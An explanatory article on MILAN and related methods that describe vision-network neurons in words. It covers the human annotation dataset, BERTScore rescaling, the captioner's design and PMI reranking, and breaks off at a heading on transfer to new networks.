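# Captioning models trained on human descriptions of vision neurons, and how well they transfer to new networks

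## What is a neuron captioner, and why train one on human descriptions?

A neuron captioner is a model that describes in a short English phrase what one neuron in an image-processing neural network responds to, such as "dog noses" or "diagonal lines". It is a tool for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. The main example is MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). They took about 20,000 neurons from seven networks, showed crowd workers the image regions that activated each one most strongly, and collected some 60,000 descriptions. They then trained a model on these descriptions to write similar ones for neurons that nobody had described.

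### Neurons, activation maps and exemplar sets

A vision network passes an image through a stack of layers. In a convolutional network, the type that most of this research concerns, each layer has from a few dozen to a couple of thousand filters. The network slides each filter across the image (or the previous layer's output) and computes a number at every position, which is higher where the local patch better fits the filter's pattern. These numbers form a grid called the filter's activation map. A filter and its map together make up a channel, and papers in this area, including *Describe-and-Dissect* (2024), use "neuron" for the whole channel rather than a single cell of the grid. "Unit" means the same thing. Vision transformers, a newer architecture, use feed-forward layers in place of these filters, and a neuron there is one hidden unit of such a layer.

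Training adjusts the neurons' filters until the network does its task well, and some neurons end up detecting things that people have words for, even though nobody programmed them to. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a neuron in a scene classifier that detects table lamps and another in an object classifier that detects bicycle wheels.

Bau and colleagues tested whether single neurons are the right thing to label. They took the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, here trained on photographs of places, and replaced them with 256 random mixtures of those neurons. The mixing was a rotation, so it lost no information and the network could still classify just as well. But the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons did. At least in that layer, individual neurons match human concepts far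 better than random mixtures do.

The simplest way to find out what a neuron detects is to run a large number of images through the network and keep those that activate it most. Hernandez and colleagues write the full set of such inputs as

$$E_i = \{x \in X : f_i(x) > \eta_i\}$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ on input $x$ and $\eta_i$ is a threshold. For a convolutional neuron, $X$ contains every possible image patch of the size that the neuron covers, which is far too many to list. So in practice MILAN keeps the 15 images with the strongest activation, and for each of them a mask over the region where the neuron fired, with the threshold at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. These 15 masked images are the neuron's exemplar set. For one neuron in ResNet, a much deeper classifier than AlexNet, they show birds and poles. For one in AlexNet's second layer, they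 show horizontal lines along the lower edges of objects.

This kind of captioner receives only an exemplar set as input, which leaves out much of the neuron's behavior. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) object that explanations built on the highest activations cover only a small part of a neuron's range. A neuron might respond to one thing at full strength and another at half strength, and the top 15 images would not show the weaker response. Hernandez and colleagues concede much of this, calling their descriptions partial and potentially noisy, but they defend exemplars on the ground that earlier work got useful results from them.

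### Matching neurons to a list of concepts

Before MILAN, the standard automatic method was Network Dissection, which treats labelling as a matching problem. Bau and colleagues assembled a dataset called Broden from five existing collections of labelled images. Its labels, most of which apply to individual pixels, cover 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours.

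The method runs every Broden image through the network and records the neuron's activation maps. For neuron $k$ it finds the threshold $T_k$ that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. It then enlarges each map to the resolution of the labels and keeps the pixels above the threshold, which gives a region $M_k(x)$ for each image $x$. Let $L_c(x)$ be the pixels that carry the label of concept $c$. The score for the pair is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover between them, summed over images:

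$$IoU_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The neuron gets the label of the highest-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size exceed it when about 8% of each overlaps the other. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold affects how many neurons count as detectors, but that the ranking of networks stays stable.

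Network Dissection also reports how people rated its labels. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, looked at 15 images with highlighted patches and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. The test covered only neurons that people had already found interpretable. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of the labels a person had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. So people could describe most of these first-layer neurons in their own words, but the concepts on Network Dissection's list usually didn't fit.

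One response is to keep the list but combine its concepts into logical formulas. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) build these labels with AND, OR and NOT, and still score them by IoU. A formula like *bird OR pole* would suit the ResNet neuron above. There are too many formulas to try them all, so the method uses beam search. It keeps the ten best formulas found so far, extends each with one more concept, scores the results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length. Beam search can miss the best formula, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces it with a search that provably finds the best one.

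A better search doesn't expand the vocabulary, though. Hernandez and colleagues describe a neuron that activates on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass without animals nearby. In a formula over labelled pixels, *grass AND animal* selects almost no pixels, because few are labelled as both, while *grass OR animal* includes grass with no animals nearby. The formula needs a way to express "near". Later work has added relative position, which can close this particular gap, but someone has to anticipate each such relation and build it in.

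Other gaps come from the labels. MILAN describes one neuron as detecting splashes of water, and "splashes" has no clear equivalent in the concept sets of either older method. Broden also deliberately omits position. It records the label "left front cat leg" from one of its source collections as "cat", "leg" and the colour. Its labels therefore can't express a description like "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which MILAN does produce.

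Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron that matches an ordinary concept scores badly if Broden lacks that concept. A low score can therefore mean either that the neuron has no clear meaning or that Broden has no word for it. Sometimes the best available label is odd. For example, Network Dissection gave the label "crosswalk" to a neuron that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

A closed list has an advantage when it contains the right word, because the method only has to pick it out. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), the later version of *Describe-and-Dissect*, leaves Network Dissection out of a comparison on neurons with known correct answers because its list may contain those answers.

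### Learning to describe

MILAN drops the list. Its core is a captioner, a learned model of $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person shown exemplar set $E$ would describe it with the words $d$. Any string of English words is a possible description, so "near", "splashes" and "top boundaries" are all available, at least if the training sentences contain words like them. (MILAN also uses a second model, of how likely annotators are to use a description for any neuron at all, to mark down phrases that would fit almost anything.)

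Hernandez and colleagues built a new dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, with three people's descriptions for each neuron, although training on the large existing collections of ordinary image captions would have been much cheaper. They needed new descriptions because a caption in a collection such as MSCOCO describes the scene in one whole photograph, while a neuron description has to name what 15 marked regions from different photographs have in common. That may be an edge, a texture or a place within an object. They note that an earlier project used an off-the-shelf captioning model to describe clusters of images, and that its descriptions missed the low-level visual similarities.

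Workers spent about 30 seconds on each description and were paid 8 cents for it, so the whole set took roughly 500 hours and cost roughly 4,800 dollars. A researcher could afford that once but would not want to repeat it for every new network, and the purpose of a captioner is to avoid that repetition. People have already described the neurons in the seed networks, which are the networks used to make the training data, so the captioner saves labour only on other networks. This is why Hernandez and colleagues write that MILAN is useful "only if it generalizes" to new architectures, datasets and training objectives.

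The older methods face this problem in a milder form. Network Dissection has no trained describer, so it computes overlaps afresh for each new network, and its list of concepts has the same gaps for all of them. A learned captioner can get worse as exemplar sets become less like those in its training data. Its errors can also be hard to notice, because a captioner like MILAN outputs a sentence for any input, and a wrong sentence may be as fluent as a correct one. Network Dissection leaves a neuron unlabeled when no concept's overlap exceeds 0.04.

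People can check the output, but this isn't cheap. Oikarinen (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, budgets about $2.20 for crowd workers to rate one explanation of one neuron, using three raters and 180 inputs. At MILAN's rates, three new human descriptions of the same neuron would cost 24 cents. Rating an explanation over 180 inputs is a different job and tests far more than glancing at 15 images, but the expense makes it clear why researchers wanted an automatic measure. They usually hold back some of the human descriptions during training and have a program score how closely the captioner's sentences match them.

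### BERTScore, raw and rescaled

Hernandez and colleagues use BERTScore, a metric from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019). Older metrics count shared words, which penalises paraphrase. *BERTScore* gives the example of the reference sentence "people like foreign cars". BLEU, the most common metric in machine translation, scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference.

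BERTScore compares meanings, or at any rate a language model's representation of them. The language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector that depends on the words around it. The metric then pairs each token in one sentence with the most similar token in the other, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity between token $i$ of the reference, which has $m$ tokens, and token $j$ of the candidate, which has $n$. Then:

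$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} s_{ij} \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i} s_{ij} \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Recall, $R$, measures how much of the reference turns up in the candidate. Precision, $P$, measures how much of the candidate has a counterpart in the reference. $F$ combines the two, and it is the figure that papers on neuron descriptions usually quote. Suppose a person wrote "animal legs" and a captioner produced "legs of birds", with these made-up similarities:

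| | legs | of | birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **animal** | .50 | .30 | .70 |
| **legs** | .95 | .40 | .50 |

The best match for "animal" is .70 and for "legs" .95, so recall is .825. The three candidate words have best matches of .95, .40 and .70, so precision is .683. $F$ is about .75.

Real similarities sit much closer together than this. In principle BERTScore runs from −1 to 1, but with RoBERTa-large, the language model that Zhang and colleagues use for English, scores often fall between .85 and .95, according to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by the metric's creators. Even unrelated sentences land above .8. The creators therefore offer a rescaled version. They pair up sentences at random from a huge crawl of the web, take the average score of those pairs as a baseline $b$, and stretch the scale so that the baseline becomes zero:

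$$\hat{F} = \frac{F - b}{1 - b}$$

Rescaling changes the scores considerably but keeps any two systems in the same order. The software's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, shows one pair of example files scoring .959 raw and .759 rescaled, which implies a baseline of about .83. With that baseline, a rescaled score of .35 corresponds to a raw score of .89, and a raw difference of .01 corresponds to a rescaled difference of about .06.

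Hernandez and colleagues call their metric BERTScore without specifying the form, but their scores are almost certainly rescaled. Their averages run from .01, for Compositional Explanations on two of the networks, to .52, for MILAN on held-out neurons of an image generator whose other neurons were in its training data. Rescaling gives an average of about .01 for text roughly as close to the reference as a random sentence would be, and raw scores from the default English model are never close to that low. If they used that model, their averages correspond to raw scores of about .83 to .92. *DeViL* (2023), a later captioning method tested on the same human descriptions, reports an average of .362 for MILAN and .382 for its own model, so it appears to use the rescaled form too. A BERTScore above .8 for a neuron description is almost certainly raw and needs converting before it can be compared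 with these figures.

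## What did the annotators see, and what did they write?

The neurons in MILANNOTATIONS come from seven networks. AlexNet and ResNet152, a ResNet with 152 layers, each appear twice: one copy learned to classify the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the other learned to classify the scenes in Places365. BigGAN, an image generator, also has an ImageNet version and a Places365 version. The seventh network is DINO, a vision transformer that learned from ImageNet photographs without using their labels. Hernandez and colleagues list these counts:

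| Network | Training images | Where the neurons come from | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | all five convolutional layers | 1,152 |
| AlexNet | Places365 | all five convolutional layers | 1,376 |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | first convolution and four residual stages | 3,904 |
| ResNet152 | Places365 | first convolution and four residual stages | 3,904 |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | six residual blocks | 3,744 |
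| BigGAN | Places365 | six residual blocks | 4,992 |
| DINO | ImageNet | first 100 hidden units in each of 12 layers | 1,200 |
| **Total** | | | **20,272** |

The project page for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives a different total, 17,000 neurons with "nearly 60,000 descriptions". These numbers are inconsistent, since three descriptions each for 17,000 neurons would make 51,000. The paper's layer-by-layer counts add up to 20,272 neurons, which would make 60,816 descriptions, so the paper's figure is better.

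The neurons are split almost equally between ImageNet and Places365, but unevenly across architectures. BigGAN supplies 43% of them, ResNet152 39%, AlexNet 12% and DINO 6%. DINO is the only transformer, so the dataset's evidence about transformers is limited to its 1,200 neurons. Taking the first 100 units of each layer should be about as good as taking a random 100, because hidden units in a feed-forward layer have no natural order. Although ResNet152 supplies many neurons, most of its 152 layers have no descriptions.

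More than two fifths of the descriptions are of synthetic images, because they describe neurons in BigGAN. BigGAN is a generator with no input photographs, so its neurons' exemplar sets contain images it generated.

### The task

The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and each task covered one neuron. The worker saw the neuron's 15 top images with the active regions highlighted, and had to write one sentence to "summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions in the images". The instructions explained that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things, and that workers should not mention that they were describing highlighted regions.

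In the body of the paper, Hernandez and colleagues describe this task a little differently, as asking what the regions have in common. Summarizing everything in the regions and finding what they share can produce different descriptions. One worker described a neuron in AlexNet's fifth layer as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". That is a fair summary, but if the neuron responds to the colours, most of the description is irrelevant. Some neurons do respond to unrelated things, like the one in the paper that fires for dog faces and cupcakes, and a list describes these correctly. A worker who sees only 15 images can't easily tell which kind of neuron it is.

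Workers had up to an hour for each description but usually took 30 seconds, or two seconds per image including typing. At 8 cents per description, that pace earned them $9.60 an hour, above the US federal minimum wage. Someone who studied the images for two minutes would have earned $2.40 an hour, so workers had no financial reason to look for a subtle pattern.

To qualify, workers needed at least 100 approved tasks on the site and an acceptance rate of at least 95%. They also had to pass a two-question test. In each question, they picked the most descriptive caption for a neuron from VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier outside the dataset. The test probably kept out people who clicked at random, but it's a weak test of whether someone can write a good description, because choosing the best caption from a list is much easier than writing one.

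### How far the annotators agreed

Three people described each neuron. Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore to measure how similar the three descriptions were, then averaged this inter-annotator agreement over each network. The last column below is the average number of words in a description, calculated from the paper's figures for each layer and weighted by the number of neurons.

| Network | Training images | Agreement (BERTScore) | Words per description |
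|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Places365 | .27 | 4.5 |
| BigGAN | ImageNet | .26 | 3.6 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | .25 | 5.4 |
| BigGAN | Places365 | .24 | 4.3 |
| DINO | ImageNet | .23 | 3.8 |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | .21 | 4.6 |
| ResNet152 | Places365 | .17 | 5.2 |

These scores are low. They are almost certainly rescaled, like the paper's other BERTScores, so zero means no more alike than random sentences. They correspond to raw scores of roughly .86 to .88. (MILAN's sentences score higher against the annotators' than the annotators' do against each other.)

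Annotators who saw the same pattern could still get a low score, because their descriptions are only four or five words long and a single word without a good match lowers the score a lot. For a neuron in AlexNet's third layer, one worker wrote "text". Hernandez and colleagues call this accurate but generic, because the neuron responds specifically to text on screens. A second worker who wrote "words on a computer screen" would have been more precise without contradicting the first, but the score would still have dropped. For a DINO neuron, a worker wrote "the crowd", where somebody else could reasonably have put "spectators" or "rows of people". A worker looking for the common element could have described the yellow and green neuron as "yellow and green things". These alternatives are invented, but they show that an average of .2 can reflect different levels of detail, different words for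 the same thing, different readings of the task, and plain mistakes.

The paper attributes the differences in agreement between networks to some having clearer exemplars than others. That may be right, but description length could also contribute. For each of the three architectures that appear twice, the version with shorter descriptions has higher agreement. Clear exemplars may need fewer words, or shorter descriptions may leave less to disagree about. Length can't be the whole explanation, since AlexNet trained on ImageNet has the longest descriptions and the third-highest agreement. The gap between .17 and .27 is poor evidence that the neurons of ResNet152 trained on Places365 are harder to interpret than AlexNet's.

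### How the wording changes with depth

The form asked for a sentence, but the annotators mostly wrote phrases. The average description has 4.5 words, and the whole collection of about 270,000 words uses 4,597 distinct ones. Nouns make up 48.7% of the words, prepositions 10.9% and adjectives 9.4%.

Hernandez and colleagues report that the mix depends on how far a layer is from the image. Annotators used more adjectives for layers close to it and more nouns for layers further away. For a classifier, the layers close to the image are the early ones. A generator works in the other direction, starting from a code and ending with a picture, so its last layers are the close ones. The table compares the annotated layers at the two ends of each network:

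| Network | Adjectives, nearest layer | Adjectives, furthest layer | Nouns, nearest layer | Nouns, furthest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 24.3% | 10.2% | 37.5% | 46.0% |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 26.8% | 17.6% | 38.4% | 45.8% |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 11.8% | 8.6% | 43.8% | 47.8% |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 11.1% | 5.5% | 47.3% | 46.3% |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | 22.8% | 7.8% | 53.6% | 52.4% |
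| BigGAN, Places365 | 13.5% | 5.4% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| DINO, ImageNet | 12.7% | 7.5% | 45.7% | 52.4% |

The adjective pattern holds in all seven networks, although in DINO the share falls to 4.4% by the fifth layer and then partly recovers. The noun pattern holds in only five networks and is slightly reversed in the other two.

On the usual interpretation, which is also given in the paper, layers near the image deal with low-level properties such as colour and texture, and layers far from it deal with objects and scenes. The descriptions fit this, which is some evidence that the annotators were responding to the neurons. If they had typed whatever came to mind, the share of adjectives would be the same at every depth.

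But one comparison is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this. The first layers of the two ImageNet classifiers have 64 neurons each, and both respond to small patches of the image. For AlexNet's first layer, 24.3% of the annotators' words were adjectives, and they used 185 distinct words. For ResNet152's, only 11.8% were adjectives, and they used 285 distinct words. The word counts can't show whether the filters in these two layers really differ that much, or whether annotators more often named the object a patch came from in the ResNet images and the patch's colour or texture in the AlexNet images.

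Vocabulary tends to grow with distance from the image as well. The second and fifth layers of AlexNet trained on Places365 both have 256 neurons, but the number of distinct words in their descriptions rises from 297 to 486. In BigGAN trained on ImageNet, the layer closest to the image has 96 neurons. Their descriptions, about 288 in total, average 2.6 words and use only 69 distinct words, so annotators must have repeated themselves a great deal. Description length shows no such steady trend. The average rises with depth from 4.8 words to 5.5 in AlexNet trained on ImageNet, but in AlexNet trained on Places365 the deepest layer has the shortest descriptions, at 4.1 words.

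### What the images left out

According to MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems*, MILAN searches thousands of images for the regions where a neuron is most active, and the annotators saw only the top 15 images. They therefore saw few of the weaker responses that concern La Rosa and colleagues.

The annotators also never saw images that failed to activate the neuron, which is a serious gap because they couldn't tell when a description was too broad. For example, one neuron fires for grass near animals but not for grass alone, and its top images show grass with animals nearby. A worker who writes "grass" has described the highlighted regions correctly, and would have to see that an empty lawn doesn't activate the neuron to learn that the description is too broad. Similarly, "text" seems like a complete description of the neuron that detects text on screens unless the worker also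 sees a street sign that doesn't activate it.

Some later methods do use this sort of evidence. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* describes one called FALCON, which looks for images that resemble a neuron's top images but activate it only weakly. Comparing the two sets can rule out a description that is too broad. MILANNOTATIONS has no such comparison images, so a captioner trained on it gets no direct evidence of what a neuron doesn't respond to.

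Workers also described each neuron without seeing the rest of the network, so they couldn't know whether a description would fit many others. Evan Hernandez, the paper's first author, told MIT News that a classifier has "tons of different neurons that detect dogs". The description "dog" would be accurate for many of them but wouldn't tell them apart. Hernandez wanted something closer to "the left side of ears on German shepherds". A worker with half a minute and no other dog neurons to compare had little reason to be that specific. MILAN's description prior is meant to compensate for this afterwards.

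Finally, the images show what activates a neuron but not what the network does with the activation. Two neurons in a classifier could have the same 15 images of dog faces, with one raising the score for "dog" and the other lowering it, and the annotators would have described them identically. In BigGAN, a neuron that is active wherever there is grass might be producing the grass or doing something else that usually happens in the same place. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and see how the output changes.

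## How does MILAN turn image regions into a sentence?

MILAN's captioner first proposes 50 phrases for a neuron's exemplar set. MILAN then scores each phrase with a formula that marks down descriptions an annotator might give to any neuron, and outputs the highest-scoring phrase. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives the full procedure, with most of the detail in an appendix.

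### From 15 images to 15 vectors

The input is the neuron's exemplar set of 15 masked images. MILAN passes each image through ResNet101, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. This encoder's weights stay frozen while MILAN is trained on neuron descriptions.

MILAN takes ResNet101's output at five depths: the first convolutional layer and each of the four residual stages. An ordinary captioning model can take its features from one late layer, but MILAN also uses earlier layers because some neurons respond to colour and texture, and late layers keep less detail about these.

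At each depth, MILAN shrinks the mask to the size of the layer's grid and uses it to select features. Let $g_{\ell,c}(x_j, p)$ be the output of channel $c$ in layer $\ell$ at position $p$ of image $x_j$, and let $m_j^{\ell}(p)$ be the shrunken mask. Each channel then contributes one number:

$$v_{j,\ell,c} = \sum_{p} m_j^{\ell}(p)\, g_{\ell,c}(x_j, p)$$

The five depths have 64, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, so each image becomes a vector $v_j$ of 3,904 numbers. (ResNet152 has the same widths, which is why each copy of it supplies 3,904 neurons to MILANNOTATIONS.)

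The formula multiplies everything outside the mask by zero, but the features under the mask still carry some information about the surroundings, because each position in a late layer depends on a large part of the image. Hernandez and colleagues intended this. They wanted the vectors to give most, but not all, of the weight to the highlighted region. For the neuron that fires for grass near animals, the masks may cover only the grass, and a captioner with no information from outside them could not mention the animals.

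The sum also discards the region's position in the image. The decoder never receives the mask, so it has to produce a description like "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" from traces of the nearby object in the features. Because the formula sums features instead of averaging them, a large region tends to give larger numbers than a small one with the same content.

### From vectors to words

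MILAN borrows its decoder from *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015), which describes a captioning model for single photographs. The model's encoder produces one vector for each location in the photograph. Its decoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that writes one word at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next. Before writing each word, it computes attention weights, which set how much each location contributes to the choice of that word.

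MILAN keeps the decoder almost unchanged but gives it images in place of locations, so that vector $v_j$ stands for the whole masked region of the $j$th exemplar. At step $t$, a small network compares each vector with the decoder's current state and gives it a relevance score $e_{tj}$. The attention weights and the resulting mixture are:

$$\alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(e_{tj})}{\sum_{k=1}^{15} \exp(e_{tk})} \qquad z_t = \sum_{j=1}^{15} \alpha_{tj}\, v_j$$

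The LSTM uses $z_t$, the previous word, and its own memory to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Its starting state comes from the plain average of the 15 vectors. The phrase ends when the LSTM produces an end marker, or after 15 steps. That limit seems to explain one odd description in the paper's random sample, "Sewer cover, text on a sign, text on a sign, text on", which is 15 tokens long counting the commas.

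Neither the average nor the weighted sum depends on the order of the images. The decoder also doesn't receive the activation values, so it can't distinguish the neuron's strongest exemplar from its fifteenth.

The attention weights change from word to word, so the decoder can draw one noun from some of the images and the next noun from others. A neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes needs this, although MILAN's description of that neuron leaves out the cupcakes. Training includes a penalty, also from Xu and colleagues, that discourages the decoder from neglecting any image:

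$$\sum_{j=1}^{15} \Big(1 - \sum_{t} \alpha_{tj}\Big)^2$$

The penalty is zero if every image receives a total attention of 1 over the whole phrase. The weights at each step add up to 1, so this would take 15 steps for 15 images, and most neuron descriptions are much shorter. A five-step phrase has a total attention of only 5 to divide among the images. The penalty is smallest when each image gets a third, so it still favours even coverage. Xu and colleagues found that the penalty improved the scores of captions for photographs and made the captions richer.

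Hernandez and colleagues train the decoder by adjusting its weights to make the annotators' words more probable. For a description with words $w_1, w_2, \dots$ the main part of the loss is

$$-\log p(d \mid E) = -\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, E)$$

MILAN's captioner trains on 90% of the training data. Training stops when the captioner's BLEU score on the other 10% has not improved for four passes through that 90%, or after 100 passes. Because BLEU counts words shared with the annotators' descriptions, this rule favours a captioner that reproduces their wording as well as their meaning.

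### Why the most probable phrase is often too general

The simplest system would stop here and output the phrase with the highest $p(d \mid E)$. Hernandez and colleagues reject this because people's descriptions are often accurate but generic, like "text" for the neuron that responds to text on screens. A better captioner would have the same problem, because if most people would write "text" for those 15 images, then "text" is the correct prediction.

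Learned text generators can produce text that is even more generic than their training data. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a dialogue model on film subtitles. Its top answer to "what is your name?" was "I don't know", and candidate answers that included a name ranked much lower.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, found something similar in captions for photographs. For each image, they took the five most frequent captions in a training set, such as "a man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court", and kept only those that were wrong for that image. On 73% of images, the captioning model gave at least one of these a higher probability than at least one caption people had written for the image. The test is lenient, since a wrong caption only has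 to be more probable than the least probable of several human ones, but it shows that a common sentence can score well without fitting the image.

MILAN's remedy is to ask how much more probable the exemplar set makes a description than it already was. The measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{pmi}(d; E) = \log \frac{p(d, E)}{p(d)\,p(E)} = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

Here $p(d)$ is the description prior, the probability that an annotator would use $d$ regardless of the neuron. MILAN estimates it with a second LSTM, a language model that Hernandez and colleagues train only on the text of MILANNOTATIONS. A phrase that annotators use often has a high $p(d)$, so its PMI is high only if the exemplars make it even more probable.

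Maximising PMI directly tends to produce disfluent text. Hernandez and colleagues point out that subtracting $\log p(d)$ discourages common function words such as "the". The subtraction also removes much of the penalty for bad grammar, because a garbled phrase is improbable both given the exemplars and in general. Li and colleagues call the subtracted term an "anti-language model" for this reason.

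The usual fix, which Hernandez and colleagues take from Wang and colleagues, is to subtract only a fraction of the prior:

$$\text{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

MILAN sets $\lambda = 0.2$, so about four fifths of the penalty for bad grammar remains. Li and colleagues show another way to understand $\lambda$. By Bayes' theorem, and ignoring a term that is the same for every description, the weighted score equals

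$$(1-\lambda)\log p(d \mid E) + \lambda \log p(E \mid d)$$

The first part favours phrases that a person would write for these images. The second favours phrases from which someone could work out that these were the images. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the score is 80% the first and 20% the second. (The equality is exact only if both probabilities come from one consistent model. MILAN estimates them with two separate networks, so for MILAN it is approximate.)

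Hernandez and colleagues don't explain how they chose 0.2. Wang and colleagues tuned the value separately for each captioning model and type of prior, and the best settings ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. With an LSTM prior like MILAN's, the best setting was 0.2 for one captioning model and 0.1 for the other two, so MILAN's choice is in line with those.

Reranking brought modest benefits in Wang and colleagues' experiments, which used a metric that gives higher scores to captions that name uncommon things. An LSTM prior raised one captioner's score from 23.7 to 24.5 and the other two captioners' scores by less than 0.1. A much cruder prior, based only on how often each word occurs, did better for all three. These results may not apply to short phrases about neurons, and reranking did raise MILAN's agreement with annotators on all four networks that Hernandez and colleagues compared.

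### A worked example

Suppose that a neuron responds to text on screens and the captioner has proposed three phrases. All the numbers here are invented.

| Candidate | $\log p(d \mid E)$ | $\log p(d)$ | Score, $\lambda = 0$ | Score, $\lambda = 0.2$ | Score, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "text" | −4.0 | −5.0 | **−4.0** | −3.0 | 1.0 |
| "text on screens" | −4.6 | −11.0 | −4.6 | **−2.4** | 6.4 |
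| "screens text of text" | −9.0 | −18.0 | −9.0 | −5.4 | **9.0** |

With $\lambda = 0$, the prior has no effect and the generic phrase scores highest. Subtracting the full prior gives the garbled phrase the highest score, because it is so improbable as English. At MILAN's setting of $\lambda = 0.2$, "text" scores −4.0 + 0.2 × 5.0 = −3.0 and "text on screens" scores −4.6 + 0.2 × 11.0 = −2.4, so the specific phrase scores highest.

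In this example, the specific phrase would win at any $\lambda$ between 0.1 and about 0.63, but other cases could be much closer. At $\lambda = 0.2$, a rare phrase beats a common one only if the gap between their values of $\log p(d)$ is more than five times the gap between their values of $\log p(d \mid E)$. Here the gaps are 6.0 and 0.6. As probabilities, "text" is about 400 times as common as "text on screens" across all neurons, and the correction converts that into a factor of about 3.3 in favor of the rarer phrase. This is enough because the captioner assigned "text" only 1.8 times the probability of "text on screens" for these images. "Text" would have won if that ratio had been four.

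### What reranking can't recover

MILAN can't score every possible string of words, so it finds candidates with beam search, as Compositional Explanations does for formulas. The search builds phrases word by word and keeps the 50 most probable at each step, judged by $p(d \mid E)$ alone. MILAN adds the prior only when it reranks the final 50.

This arrangement helps keep the descriptions fluent. Li and colleagues found that their model tended to choose ungrammatical answers when it subtracted the prior during the search, even though in theory a $\lambda$ below 1 should prevent this. Candidates drawn from $p(d \mid E)$ alone are mostly grammatical, so whichever one is selected will probably read well.

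The drawback is that the prior can only choose among phrases that are already fairly probable under the captioner. Suppose the neuron in the example responds to subtitles, and the least probable of the 50 candidates has a $\log p(d \mid E)$ of −7.0. The phrase "subtitles on televisions" has −7.5, and a $\log p(d)$ of −27.0 because annotators hardly ever write it. Its weighted score would be −7.5 + 5.4 = −2.1, which is higher than the −2.4 for "text on screens". But MILAN never computes that score, whatever the value of $\lambda$, because the phrase isn't among the 50 candidates in the beam.

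The search can also drop a phrase early. If "subtitles" isn't among the 50 most probable first words, every phrase that begins with it is lost at the first step, however well the rest would have fitted. Near-duplicates make this worse, because "text on screens", "text on a screen" and "text on the screen" take up three places for one idea. Li and colleagues warn that reranking depends heavily on having a diverse enough list, and they used a beam of 200 candidates.

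A larger beam would recover "subtitles on televisions", but it wouldn't help with a concept to which the captioner gives almost no probability. The decoder also can't produce words outside its vocabulary, which comes from the training descriptions. So the prior can make MILAN more specific about things the captioner already recognises, but it can't add a concept the captioner hasn't learned.

### Where the target network comes in

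MILAN uses the target network only to produce the exemplar set. The captioner never receives the network's weights, its architecture, its training task, or the neuron's layer. Two neurons with the same exemplar set therefore get the same description, even if one is in AlexNet and the other is in a transformer.

Hernandez and colleagues call MILAN "largely model-agnostic". In *CoSy*, a framework for testing neuron descriptions, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) likewise class it as architecture-agnostic, meaning it can be applied to any vision model. That does not establish how accurate its descriptions will be. Kopf and colleagues also note that MILAN depends on a black-box captioning model and requires a specially collected dataset, which limits its use on tasks beyond that dataset.

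A new architecture can thus affect the captioner only through the images and masks it produces. For example, a transformer divides an image into square patches and computes each hidden unit's activation once per patch, so its masks would follow that grid. Another network might have more neurons that respond to several unrelated things, so its exemplar sets would be more mixed. If the new network's exemplar sets resemble those in the training data, the change of architecture shouldn't matter.

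A change of images could be a more serious problem. If someone trained a network on medical scans and used scans to find its exemplars, the images would be unfamiliar to both parts of the captioner, because ResNet101 was trained on ImageNet photographs and the decoder was trained on descriptions of photographs and BigGAN's imitations of them. ResNet101 also limits what the captioner can distinguish. If it gives two kinds of region nearly the same features, the decoder will describe them in nearly the same way, even if the target network separates them perfectly. Running a different image collection through the same network can also change a neuron's top 15 images, and therefore its description.

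The description prior $p(d)$ also doesn't depend on the target network, which partly defeats its purpose of telling that network's neurons apart. Hernandez and colleagues estimate it from descriptions of the seed networks, so "dog" gets the same adjustment whether the target network has one dog neuron or hundreds.

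## How well does it transfer to new architectures, datasets and training tasks?

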